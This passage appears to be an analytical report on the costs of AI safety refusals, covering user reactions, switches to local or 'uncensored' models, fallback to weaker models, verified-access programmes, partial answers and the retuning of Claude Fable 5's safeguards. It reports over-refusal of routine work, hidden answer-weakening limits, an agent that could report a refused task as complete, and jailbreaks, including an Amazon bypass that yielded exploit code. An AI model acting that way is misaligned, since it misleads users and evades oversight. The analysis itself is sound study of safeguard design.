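The research gives some reason to expect each refusal to be more of a burden than the last. Perceived burdens add up across tasks, and a bad experience with one control can turn people against others. But none of these studies measured how much worse a twentieth refusal is than a first, so the values of r are assumptions. The burden could also fall with repetition. Someone might lose an hour working out why the first request failed and then need only a minute to avoid the same problem next time. In that case, refusals concentrated on a few people would do less damage than the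 same number spread widely. Such learning is less likely when a safeguard blocks a whole subject, because there may be no acceptable wording to learn.

Even a small rise in harm from one refusal to the next can change the best threshold. In the earlier example, setting B stopped one more attack every two days than setting A, and was worthwhile if one leak did more harm than about 6,600 equally harmful refusals. If all the refusals fall on the same 100 people, each person gets 38 a day under setting B instead of five. If a person's first refusal of the day does harm c, and each later one does 0.1c more than the one before, the daily total is 600c under setting A and 10,830c under setting B. Setting B is then worthwhile only if a leak does more harm than about 20,500 first refusals, roughly three times as many as before.

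The extended cost formula accounts for more people leaving as the average refusal rate rises, but an average doesn't show how many refusals each person gets. All three columns of the table above have the same number of refusals, so they would give the same refusal rate for the same traffic. To tell them apart, a developer would have to count how many users had one refusal in a given period, how many had two, and so on, including users who left during that period.

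## What people do when an AI system refuses them

Someone whose request an AI system refuses can try again, explain why they need the answer, give up or take the request elsewhere. How much harm the refusal does depends on which of these they do. The best evidence covers the next message a user sends, and there is much less evidence about where people go after that.

### Trying again or giving up

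Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied conversations from WildChat and a similar public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. A model can refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another because its output is partly random. Kireyev compared conversations that began with similar requests to estimate how much a refusal changed the chance that the user sent another message. Users of one model, Koala-13b, seemed 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal before this adjustment, but only 3 points less likely after it.

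Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of model and traffic. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. It had no clear effect in the other six. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4. The published figures imply that about 34% of its refused users would have continued if the model had answered, but only about 17% did.

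Across all 13 samples, users sent another message after about 14% of roughly 22,000 refusals. Kireyev had a language model classify these messages, along with a sample of messages that followed answers.

| Next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats, rephrases or refines the request | 58% | 83% |
| Tries to manipulate or pressure the model | 20% | 7% |
| Starts a new topic | 10% | 8% |
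| Complains | 8% | 1% |
| Thanks, small talk or other | 4% | 2% |

The percentages leave out empty messages. They imply that users repeated or rephrased the request in the same conversation after only about 7% of refusals.

Some people who left a conversation after a refusal probably tried again in a new one. In the three largest WildChat samples, Kireyev matched refused conversations with answered ones that had nearly the same opening request. Between 77% and 84% of these pairs came from a single internet address, which usually means one person or household. If someone opens five chats to get one answer, the log can contain four abandoned conversations and one success. Some of the other people would have stopped even if the system had answered, because they would have had what they wanted.

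The study also can't show how people react to wrongful refusals in particular. Kireyev analysed only requests that a moderation system had scored as at least slightly risky, so some of the refusals were correct. In one GPT-3.5 sample, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, which made the model try again, often successfully. Some of these users may have been testing its limits. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and both collections come from research sites that many enthusiasts use.

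Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failure to make progress, and 90% followed three or fewer. This suggests that some people leave quickly, but the figures describe only those who left, so they don't show how likely a person is to leave after one failure. The failures also weren't safety refusals.

Experiments have mostly measured opinions. In an early experiment from 2024, Joel Wester and colleagues tested styles of refusal on about 105 people, who found brief refusals without a reason more frustrating and less useful than informative ones. For *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues had 599 people each rate 18 responses, which included correct answers, false answers and refusals, depending on the group. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then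 refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

A refused user might therefore be happier with a weaker model that gives a wrong answer, and part of the harm from the refusal would then be a mistake that nobody traces back to it. Explanations made refusals more acceptable when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent, which fits the idea that users eventually lose patience. However, the refusals in this experiment were about missing or conflicting information, not safety, and the participants had no work that depended on the answers.

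### Explaining and rephrasing

Explaining that a request is legitimate may not help. In the cyber defence competition described earlier, the models refused prompts that mentioned authorisation more often than prompts that didn't, although this is weak evidence that the mention caused the refusals. The reporters Soni and Singh write that attackers in recent breaches persuaded models that they were doing legitimate defence work, and that this left AI companies wary of loosening their safeguards.

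Verification programmes let users support their explanations with evidence, but they take time. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an angry blog post by a product engineer, describes how Claude found a security flaw in the engineer's own product before a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer describes the fix as one line, but applying for an exemption would have meant submitting an identity document, giving up any exemption from data retention and waiting several business days, with no guarantee of approval. One post can't show how often this happens.

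Rephrasing a refused request often works, but it can also make an honest user look like an attacker. Campbell and colleagues looked at the ten prompts closest in meaning to each prompt in their collection. When the models had refused a prompt, they had also refused 32.7% of its neighbours, compared with 12.3% for prompts they had answered. If models refuse rephrased requests at the same rate as these neighbours, a rephrased request has about a two in three chance of getting an answer. This is a rough estimate, because the neighbours could come from other people and go to different models.

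The same figure shows how an honest user might trigger a rule that ends a session after three flags. Someone who rephrases a refused request up to twice would have about an 11% chance of being refused both times, making three flags with the original refusal. If rephrased requests were refused at the study's average rate of 12.2%, the chance would be 1.5%, so rephrasing is one way false flags cluster.

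An AI agent working alone may not be able to rephrase a refused request. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent responding to a break-in could be refused partway through and still report the task as complete, leaving the system exposed.

### Switching to another model

The best-documented case of switching models after a refusal comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into its systems, and its security team tried to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that safeguards on commercial models blocked the team's requests because the requests contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's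 own machines.

Hugging Face writes that AI let it finish an analysis in hours instead of the usual days, but doesn't say how much time it lost to refusals. Switching to a downloadable model also kept the attacker's data, and any passwords or keys in it, inside the company. Hugging Face, which has a commercial interest in downloadable models, recommends having one ready before an incident, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

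Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) summarises interviews with other security researchers who describe similar frustrations. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, complains that limits change almost daily, even for users in the vetted programmes. He thinks this pushes serious researchers towards models they can run themselves. An anonymous researcher at a smartphone component maker says the tools are almost useless outside Anthropic's programme once they detect security work.

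People also switch to local models for reasons other than refusals. Paolo Stagno of the security company CrowdFense told the same interviewer that he prefers local models for finding vulnerabilities because he doesn't want the details to leak through a cloud service. Soni and Singh note that models such as GLM-5.2 are also cheaper and nearly as capable. A count of researchers who use local models would therefore overstate how many left because of refusals.

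It is also hard to measure how many employees turn to unapproved AI tools because an approved one refused them. Kireyev's logs can't show this because each log covers a single service. A survey that only counted unapproved AI use couldn't show it either, since people also choose these tools because they are better, cheaper or more familiar. A reliable estimate would require asking employees about the last time an approved tool refused them and what they did next.

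### Models with their refusals removed

Some people modify downloadable models to stop them from refusing, then share the results. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 of these "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

These downloads don't show how many people use the models. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open models, warns that automated systems and repeated downloads inflate such figures, especially for small models. Downloads can also understate the number of users, because a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of people. The average also hides large differences between models. The tenth most downloaded model had about 2.6 million downloads, so the top ten accounted for at least 14% of the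 total.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classified 25% as openly malicious and 75% as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots made up 37% of the applications and cybersecurity tools 16%. An AI model did the classifying, and the researchers didn't check its accuracy against human judgement.

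The supply of these models seems to have grown mainly because they became easier to make and install. Producers released about 89 original models per month until a new tool simplified the process in late 2025, and about 338 per month afterwards. Developers had already started building applications faster in mid-2025, as a service that makes the models easy to install matured. Neither change shows that commercial models were refusing more often. To learn whether refusals lead people to these models, researchers would need to ask those who download them whether another system had refused them first, and for what kind of request.

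### The "safety penalty"

Talos, the threat research group at the technology company Cisco, calls the burden that refusals place on defenders a "safety penalty". When a model won't examine malicious software, an analyst has to do it by hand, which can slow the response to an attack. Attackers don't face this delay because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. Talos argues that the penalty was worth accepting when the best commercial models were far ahead, but that downloadable models have now closed most of the gap.

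Talos advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to plan for what it calls operational sovereignty, meaning that the organisation itself decides what its AI may do. A team could host its own model, rent computing from a provider that adds no restrictions, or share a model with other organisations in its industry. It could also keep its commercial model and automatically send refused requests to a less restricted one.

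Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in how companies equip their security teams. Talos gives no refusal rates of its own and relies heavily on the Hugging Face case. It says the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response, but Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention a delay. Talos acknowledges that most organisations lack Hugging Face's expertise, so the case is better evidence that a prepared team can recover from refusals than that an ordinary team could.

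The advice to measure refusals is sound whatever Cisco's interests are, but besides the refusal rate, a team should record what each refused task was, how long the delay lasted and whether the refusal was justified. Automatically sending refused requests to a second model is riskier. If an intruder takes over an employee's account or slips instructions into a document the model reads, the commercial model might refuse to help, but the second model would then comply. Talos says that organisations should have their own safeguards, and a team that reroutes refusals would need them on the second model.

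### How far the workplace comparison holds

The compliance budget describes people who can't avoid a security control, but a customer can leave an AI service after one refusal. The idea fits better when leaving is hard, as it is for an employee with only one approved AI tool or a company that has built its product around one model. Even then, the evidence on AI refusals doesn't show that people tolerate refusals up to a certain number and then stop.

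Workarounds and departures also affect security differently. Sharing a password usually exposes an employer to risk, while a novelist who takes a refused scene to another chatbot probably harms nobody's security. The security harm from moving, s in the extended cost formula, is therefore close to zero for the novelist. It may even have been negative for Hugging Face, whose move kept sensitive data inside the company, but it could be large for an employee who pastes customer records into a personal account.

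When users leave, developers can also lose sight of dangerous activity. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered a team of Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had used Claude against roughly 30 companies and government agencies. Talos says that after AI companies banned state-sponsored attackers, these groups moved to models they run themselves, where no provider can watch for misuse. That is a reason to count lost monitoring as a drawback of blocking, but it doesn't mean developers should keep helping attackers in order to observe them.

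Employers also know more about the people they restrict than AI developers do. A manager can ask an employee why a control got in the way and grant an exception the same day. An AI developer usually has only the text of the request and the account's history, so a user who keeps trying because they need to finish a report can look like an attacker.

### Do most refused users lose much?

Refusals arguably do users little harm. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined samples from the same two collections that Kireyev used and found that refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat. Users gave feedback mainly about poor answers, not refusals. In six of 13 samples, Kireyev found no clear effect of refusals on whether users continued. Many rephrased requests probably succeed, and other capable models are easy to reach. For someone with a casual question,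 a refusal may be less of a problem than an ordinary wrong answer.

But a lack of complaints is poor evidence that people lost little. Kireyev's figures imply that users complained in their next message after only about 1% of refusals, while most sent no further messages in that conversation. Averages also give little weight to the specialists whom safeguards refuse most often. The case that people lose little is therefore convincing for casual users but much weaker for people whose daily work resembles an attack.

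Developers could use data they already have to test whether refusals cause users to leave. If a safeguard refuses requests that score above 0.7, a developer can compare users whose requests scored 0.69 with users whose requests scored 0.71. The requests should be very similar on average, but only the second group was refused. The developer could follow both groups for several months and compare how many left. Reviewers would need to check a sample of the requests to separate legitimate users from attackers.

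This comparison would avoid the need to answer risky requests on purpose, a problem Kireyev raises with ordinary experiments. It would measure the effect only for requests near the threshold, but those are the requests whose outcome changes when a developer adjusts the threshold slightly. Repeating it separately for people with no, one or several earlier refusals would show whether each further refusal does more harm than the last.

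Account records can't show where people went after a refusal, so the developer would also have to ask a sample of refused users what they did next, including those who left the service. Employers could check their own network logs for a rise in visits to unapproved AI services in the hour after an approved tool refuses a request. If most refused users finished the same task within a few minutes and kept using the service, a stricter threshold would be easier to justify. If biologists or security teams left after two or three refusals, or moved confidential work to personal accounts, the average refusal rate would greatly understate the harm from refusals.

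## Alternatives to a flat refusal

A developer can make false alarms less harmful without changing its classifier by responding to flagged requests with something other than a refusal. It might pass the request to a weaker model, relax the safeguard for people it has vetted, or give an answer that leaves out the dangerous details. All of these reduce what a legitimate user loses, but they can also give an attacker more than a refusal would.

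### How fallback changes the cost formula

With fallback, a legitimate user loses only the difference between two models' answers, plus the interruption. An attacker gets only what the weaker model can offer. If c₂ is the user's loss and L₂ is the harm an attacker can do with the weaker model's answer, the average cost per request is

cost = (1 − p) × F × c₂ + p × (1 − D) × L + p × D × L₂

and the cheapest point on the ROC curve is where

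slope = (1 − p)c₂ / p(L − L₂)

The table applies this to the earlier example, where setting B flags about 3,300 more legitimate requests a day than setting A and catches one more attack every two days.

| User's loss, as a share of the loss from a refusal | Harm an attacker can still do, as a share of a full leak | Setting B is worthwhile if a full leak does more harm than |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% (flat refusal) | 6,600 refusals |
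| 20% | 1% | about 1,300 refusals |
| 20% | 50% | about 2,600 refusals |
| 20% | 90% | about 13,200 refusals |

A fallback therefore justifies a stricter threshold only if legitimate users lose a smaller share of what they wanted than attackers do. In the last row, users lose 20% and attackers lose 10%, so the developer should flag fewer requests than it would if it refused every flagged request.

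At a fixed threshold, the developer still has to choose between fallback and refusal. Setting A flags about 500 legitimate requests and nine attacks a day. If fallback removes 80% of the harm of a refusal, it spares users the harm of 400 refusals a day, but it also gives nine attackers an answer from the weaker model. If they couldn't get that answer any other way, fallback is better only when each such answer does less harm than about 44 refusals. If the weaker model is already publicly available with the same safeguards, attackers can query it directly, so fallback gives them almost nothing new.

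Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and 89.6% on two cybersecurity tests and 85.1% on a protein design test. Opus 5.5, a less capable model, scored 67.6%, 81.3% and 82.6% with its safeguards off. These gaps are small, but they are only a rough measure of what fallback denies attackers. An attack may depend on one hard step that only the stronger model can manage, and Opus 5.5 normally has its own safeguards, which block most cyber work according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Those safeguards make fallback safer than the scores suggest, but they also mean that both models may refuse a security analyst.

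### Fallback in Claude Fable 5

At launch, Fable 5 passed a request to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, when its classifiers detected cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened, whereas a separate limit on AI research could weaken answers without telling them. By August, the weaker model used for biology requests was the newer Opus 5.

Anthropic defended the broad biology block by comparing it with withholding the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers. By that comparison, fallback harmed almost nobody, because people in other fields got the stronger model sooner and biologists kept roughly what they already had. But biologists lose much more if fallback is compared with a precise classifier that would have let most of their questions through.

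Companies that use Fable 5 through its API had to request fallback each time. Bricken and colleagues explain that there was no setting for a whole account. Besides "cyber" and "bio", a refusal could carry the label "reasoning_extraction", for attempts to extract a summary of the model's reasoning. When fallback ran, the response named the model that had answered. But if the API streamed the answer in pieces and the classifier fired before the first piece, nothing in the stream marked the switch, and the customer had to check the usage record at the end. A company that records only which model it requested will therefore attribute mistakes made by Opus, the fallback model, to Fable.

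Anthropic could run the fallback itself on its API and on its platform at Amazon Web Services. On Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, customers had to set it up in their own software. The fallback could fail when Opus was overloaded, and the customer then got a refusal with the name of a model to try.

Anthropic's billing changes removed most of the financial cost. At launch, it did not charge for the input when a classifier blocked a request before any output. Switching models partway through a conversation normally means paying 1.25 or 2 times the usual input price for the new model to process all the earlier text, but Anthropic charged 10% of the usual price. Customers who ran the fallback themselves had to claim this discount within five minutes, with an otherwise identical prompt.

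### When fallback fails

In a long agent run, one false alarm can affect many steps, because after a fallback, later turns in the same conversation also go to the weaker model. Sending the request to Fable again doesn't help, because the flagged text is still in the conversation and triggers another block. If each step has an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm and the agent never returns to the stronger model, about 5% of the steps in 200-step runs go to the weaker one. At 0.38% per step, about 30% do. A developer that reported only the share of steps flagged would understate the share sent to the weaker model by a factor of about 80 to 100.

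Switching models partway through a response can break work that must follow a strict format. Agents act by writing commands that other software reads, and an incomplete command is usually useless. Bricken and colleagues advise developers to remove incomplete commands before the second model continues. Some test set-ups can't switch models at all. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, every task where a safeguard intervened scored zero on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. On most other benchmarks, an Opus model finished the interrupted tasks.

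If only the stronger model can do the job, falling back to a weaker one doesn't help the user. It can be worse than a refusal, because the user might spend an afternoon checking a plausible wrong answer before trying another tool. In that case, c₂ is greater than c in the cost formula.

### Verified access

Verification shows who is making a request, which the text alone can't establish. Attacks should be rarer among vetted users, which favours a higher threshold for refusal. If 1 in a million requests from this group is an attack, rather than 10 in a million, setting B is worthwhile only when a leak does more harm than about 66,000 refusals, ten times the earlier figure.

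The best threshold for everyone else becomes stricter instead. If half of the legitimate requests in a subject come from people who join the programme, attacks become about twice as common among the remaining requests, and the break-even figure falls from 6,600 refusals to 3,300. People whom the developer has rejected or not yet approved could then face a stricter safeguard than before.

In October 2026 Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers. Blanco (2026) explains in *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* that the change merged the program with Project Glasswing, an earlier programme for organisations that secure critical software. All three tiers include Mythos 5.1. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026) reports that higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter checks on identity and security. Some requests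 stay blocked for everyone. Escape, a security company in the programme, gives writing ransomware as an example.

OpenAI's equivalent began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of Daybreak, its range of security products. Even after approval, OpenAI reduces refusals only when an administrator has enabled the option and the user turns it on for a request.

| Programme | Who can apply | Work it covers |
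|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Security monitoring, incident response, malware analysis |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing and red-teaming |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Biological research and development |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Code review, malware analysis, incident response |
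| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Advanced security testing and vulnerability research |
| OpenAI, life science access | Selected institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers on dual-use biology |

Anthropic also has a third cyber tier, called Specialized Access.

The life science programmes have been slower to open. By August 2026, Anthropic had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government, but other biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to Opus models. Researchers could apply by the time Mythos 5.2 came out in November. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects.

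Published figures on uptake are sparse and mostly describe plans. Anthropic announced it was expanding Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. According to SecurityBrief US, OpenAI was expanding its cyber programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Neither OpenAI's help page for Daybreak nor Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 gives an acceptance rate or a waiting time. The engineer whose blog post was cited in the previous section expected to wait several business days, which is too long for someone dealing with a break-in.

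These programmes suit large, established organisations best. An independent researcher can apply for Daybreak Blue, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards at that level, and individuals can't apply for Red. Teams outside the US may also have to wait. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, and said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access within the US and abroad. If 60% of wrongful refusals fell on people who qualified for a programme, and half of those people joined, 70% of wrongful refusals would remain even if verification ended them for members.

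Members also give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse, which may be a problem for a security team with clients' confidential files. PyTorchKR reported in October that members of the cyber programme had to accept data retention. The terms for Mythos 5.2 are looser, since eligible members who already had a zero-retention agreement can keep that agreement. Anthropic is also introducing a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure and monitors it automatically, which should reduce the loss of privacy for companies that can run it.

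A stolen account could cancel the benefit of verification. If 1,000 verified accounts each send 100 requests a day, and a thief uses one of them to send ten attacks a day, one request in 10,000 from the vetted group is an attack, ten times the rate in the public example. L may also be higher, because someone who can steal a verified account is probably a more capable attacker. This is a good reason for strict login rules. PyTorchKR reports that members with Defense Access must switch to phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys by 15 December 2026. OpenAI lists identity verification and hardware security keys among the things approved individuals should check. But such rules take time and money to follow, and they may deter the small teams that already have the most trouble qualifying.

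Developers can also offer the result of a task without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and give the user only a specific output, such as a patch or an alert, so the user can't ask the model to write an attack. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans can use one such product to scan their own code. This could help teams that don't qualify for a verification programme, but only with tasks the product's designers anticipated. An attacker who has obtained somebody else's code could also get some value from a list of its flaws.

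### Partial answers

A partial answer gives general information but omits the details that would make it dangerous. OpenAI described one version in 2025, in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. OpenAI had previously trained its models to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. Safe-completion training instead judges the answer and rewards the model for being as helpful as the safety policy allows. OpenAI used it for GPT-5 and reported more helpful answers, better safety on dual-use requests and less severe failures.

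Users also seem to prefer partial answers to refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 people in the United States eight requests each, along with a harmless or malicious reason for each. Participants read a response that GPT-4o had written in advance: a full answer, a partial answer, a refusal with an explanation, a refusal that offered a related topic, or a bare refusal. They rated it on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration.

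Full answers got the best ratings. Partial answers lowered positive ratings less than half as much as bare refusals did, and the other two styles fell in between. Whether the response matched the participant's expectations explained more of the variation in ratings than any other factor, while the reason for the request explained almost none. Participants playing malicious users disliked a correct refusal even more than those playing honest users disliked a wrongful one. A developer that tuned its responses to please users in general would therefore also be tuning them to please attackers.

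The ratings collected by Zheng and colleagues probably overstate how much partial answers help legitimate users. The study defined a partial answer as one that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and does not disclose that anything is missing. Participants rated each response immediately and did not have to use it for real work. Someone who needed the missing detail might be pleased at first and annoyed later. A program that counts refusals by searching for phrases like "I can't help" would also miss such answers, so a developer could appear to reduce over-refusal by making answers vague. Telling users what has been left out would avoid both problems, though it might lower the ratings.

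Current training may discourage partial answers. Zheng and colleagues tested nine language models and found that the models gave partial answers less often than the other kinds of refusal. Several reward models, which score answers during training, often scored partial answers lowest.

A partial answer gives an attacker at least as much as a refusal would, but it can leak less than the full answer an attacker gets when a safeguard misses the request. Suppose a safeguard blocks 95% of attacks and the model answers the rest in full. Giving a partial answer to every attack would do less harm only if a partial answer did less than 5% of the harm of a full one.

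That comparison treats each answer separately, but attackers can combine answers. Using Glukhov and colleagues' measure, 20 independent answers that each leak 0.1 units could together raise an attacker's confidence in the correct solution from 10% to 90%. But general information may add up to very little if every step of a project needs precise instructions, as in the weapons model that Sharma and colleagues used.

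Zheng and colleagues did not test whether attackers can extract more harmful information from partial answers than from refusals, because they screened every response to make sure it was harmless. An evaluator could test this by having the same paid testers attack two versions of one model, one trained to refuse and the other to answer partially. The evaluator would need to grade everything each tester had collected by the end, since grading answers one at a time would miss what they reveal together.

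## How Anthropic retuned Claude Fable 5's safeguards after release

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and its successors several times and publicly explained most of the changes. Some changes move a safeguard along its ROC curve, and others move it to a better curve. Anthropic also changed its policy on which requests to block, which redraws the curve by changing which requests count as attacks. To distinguish these kinds of change, we would need both error rates before and after each one, but Anthropic rarely published both rates.

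| Date (2026) | Change | Effect on legitimate requests | Evidence on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with a wide safety margin | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of an external bug bounty |
| 10 June | Hidden limits on AI development become visible fallbacks | Anthropic warns of more false positives | No rates before and after |
| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier | More flags in routine coding and debugging | Blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases |
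| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | "Would still generally trigger" |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch | About as robust as Fable 5 against an automated attacker |

### The launch and the safety margin

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models explains that the company put the robustness and coverage of its classifiers first to launch sooner, and left their precision for later.

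This made Fable 5's safeguards strict. Anthropic's earlier trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked 0.05% of requests for refusal. If a session contains ten requests, that rate would interrupt at most 0.5% of sessions. Anthropic reported only that Fable 5 fell back in less than 5% of sessions, so its rate could have been ten times as high. Part of the difference comes from wider coverage, since Anthropic's older biology classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons.

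Another part comes from the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and the requests Anthropic wants to block should score at least 0.7. If it sometimes scores a harmful request at only 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 will still catch that request, but will also block every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.7. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In a later post, Anthropic explains that the margin includes a large fraction of low-risk security work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems.

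The margin also protects against minor jailbreaks. A jailbreak can make a request look safer than it is, which lowers its score. If a jailbreak lowers scores by 0.15, a request that should score 0.6 scores 0.45 and gets through, but it was probably harmless. A request that should score 0.7 still scores 0.55, so the classifier blocks it. A jailbreak has to lower scores by at least 0.2 to let through a request that Anthropic wants to block. At the end of June, Anthropic considered all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 to be minor.

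A margin gives little protection against methods that greatly lower a score. If an attacker splits a task into ordinary-looking questions that each score 0.1, the developer would have to block almost every request to catch them.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the day after launch, asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* points out that the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers and can change without a new model, so the company may have adjusted it in between. Goldman (2026), *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for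 launch".

These reports show that the classifiers blocked some plainly harmless requests, and Karpathy had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. But the reports can't show how often this happened, because people rarely post about requests that go through. The Executive Brief's headline, *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, wrongly applies a figure for fallbacks of every kind to blocked greetings, which came from individual bug reports.

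### Hidden limits on AI development

Fable 5 launched with hidden limits on AI research, which covered work such as building training pipelines or designing AI chips. The system could weaken answers by modifying the prompt or adjusting the model internally. The original system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The revised description of the safeguard, from 11 June, leaves out this estimate.

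The small average could hide a large effect on a few customers. If the affected organisations made up 0.1% of customers and each sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have weakened the responses to about 30% of their requests. AI laboratories probably send much more traffic than average, which would lower that share.

Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable could speed up competitors who build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Critics objected to both the restriction and the secrecy. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who argued that the policy would increase the imbalance of power because Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access for his work without being told.

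Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy the day after launch, so that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert credits the company for the quick change but writes that it doesn't fully repair the broken trust.

The outcry started because a paragraph in the system card disclosed the limits, not because users had noticed weak answers. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might have received no complaints, however much harm the limits did.

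### Do visible safeguards have to refuse more?

In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic explained why it originally chose an invisible safeguard. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and getting that right takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, with very few false positives.

The argument is partly right. After a refusal, attackers know to reword the request and try again, and a developer that wants to catch the new versions may have to block a wider range of requests. Attackers who get a weakened answer might not realise there is a safeguard to get around.

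But a well-resourced attacker can discover the limits by measuring Fable's performance. If the limits cut its success rate on a type of programming task from 80% to 60%, an attacker who ran about 80 tasks that were openly for frontier AI development and 80 similar ones disguised as something else would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An AI laboratory could easily do this, but a student with three questions could not, so the secrecy would work best against the people Anthropic had least reason to worry about.

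A safeguard with a lower false positive rate can still do more harm. Someone who sees a fallback can try another model within minutes, while someone who gets a deliberately weakened answer might spend hours building on it. If the fallback wastes five minutes and the weakened answer wastes four hours, a visible safeguard could produce 48 times as many false positives as a hidden one before it did more harm.

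Hidden false positives are also harder to correct, because users can't report mistakes they don't know about. Even users the limits never affect have to wonder whether a poor answer is an ordinary error or a deliberate one.

Anthropic's description of the new safeguard also weakens its argument. Although the classifiers for AI development are now visible, Anthropic still describes them in the revised system card as narrowly targeted and unlikely to affect the vast majority of AI research. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Without false-positive rates from before and after the change, outsiders can't tell whether making the classifiers visible caused an increase.

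Developers can also deny attackers immediate feedback, without weakening anyone's answers, by monitoring conversations after the model has replied. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic has used since June. After each response, the system uses a short instruction to prompt Claude to assess the conversation for misuse and give it a priority for human review. When the system wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations with Fable 5, it catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These rates don't count misuse that the stronger classifier misses.

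A 1% false positive rate would be very high for a classifier that blocks requests, but here a mistake mainly takes up review time. However, the attacker gets the answer before the review. This matters less for distillation, which takes many requests, than for attacks where a single answer is dangerous.

### The Amazon bypass and the July classifier

Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

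The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

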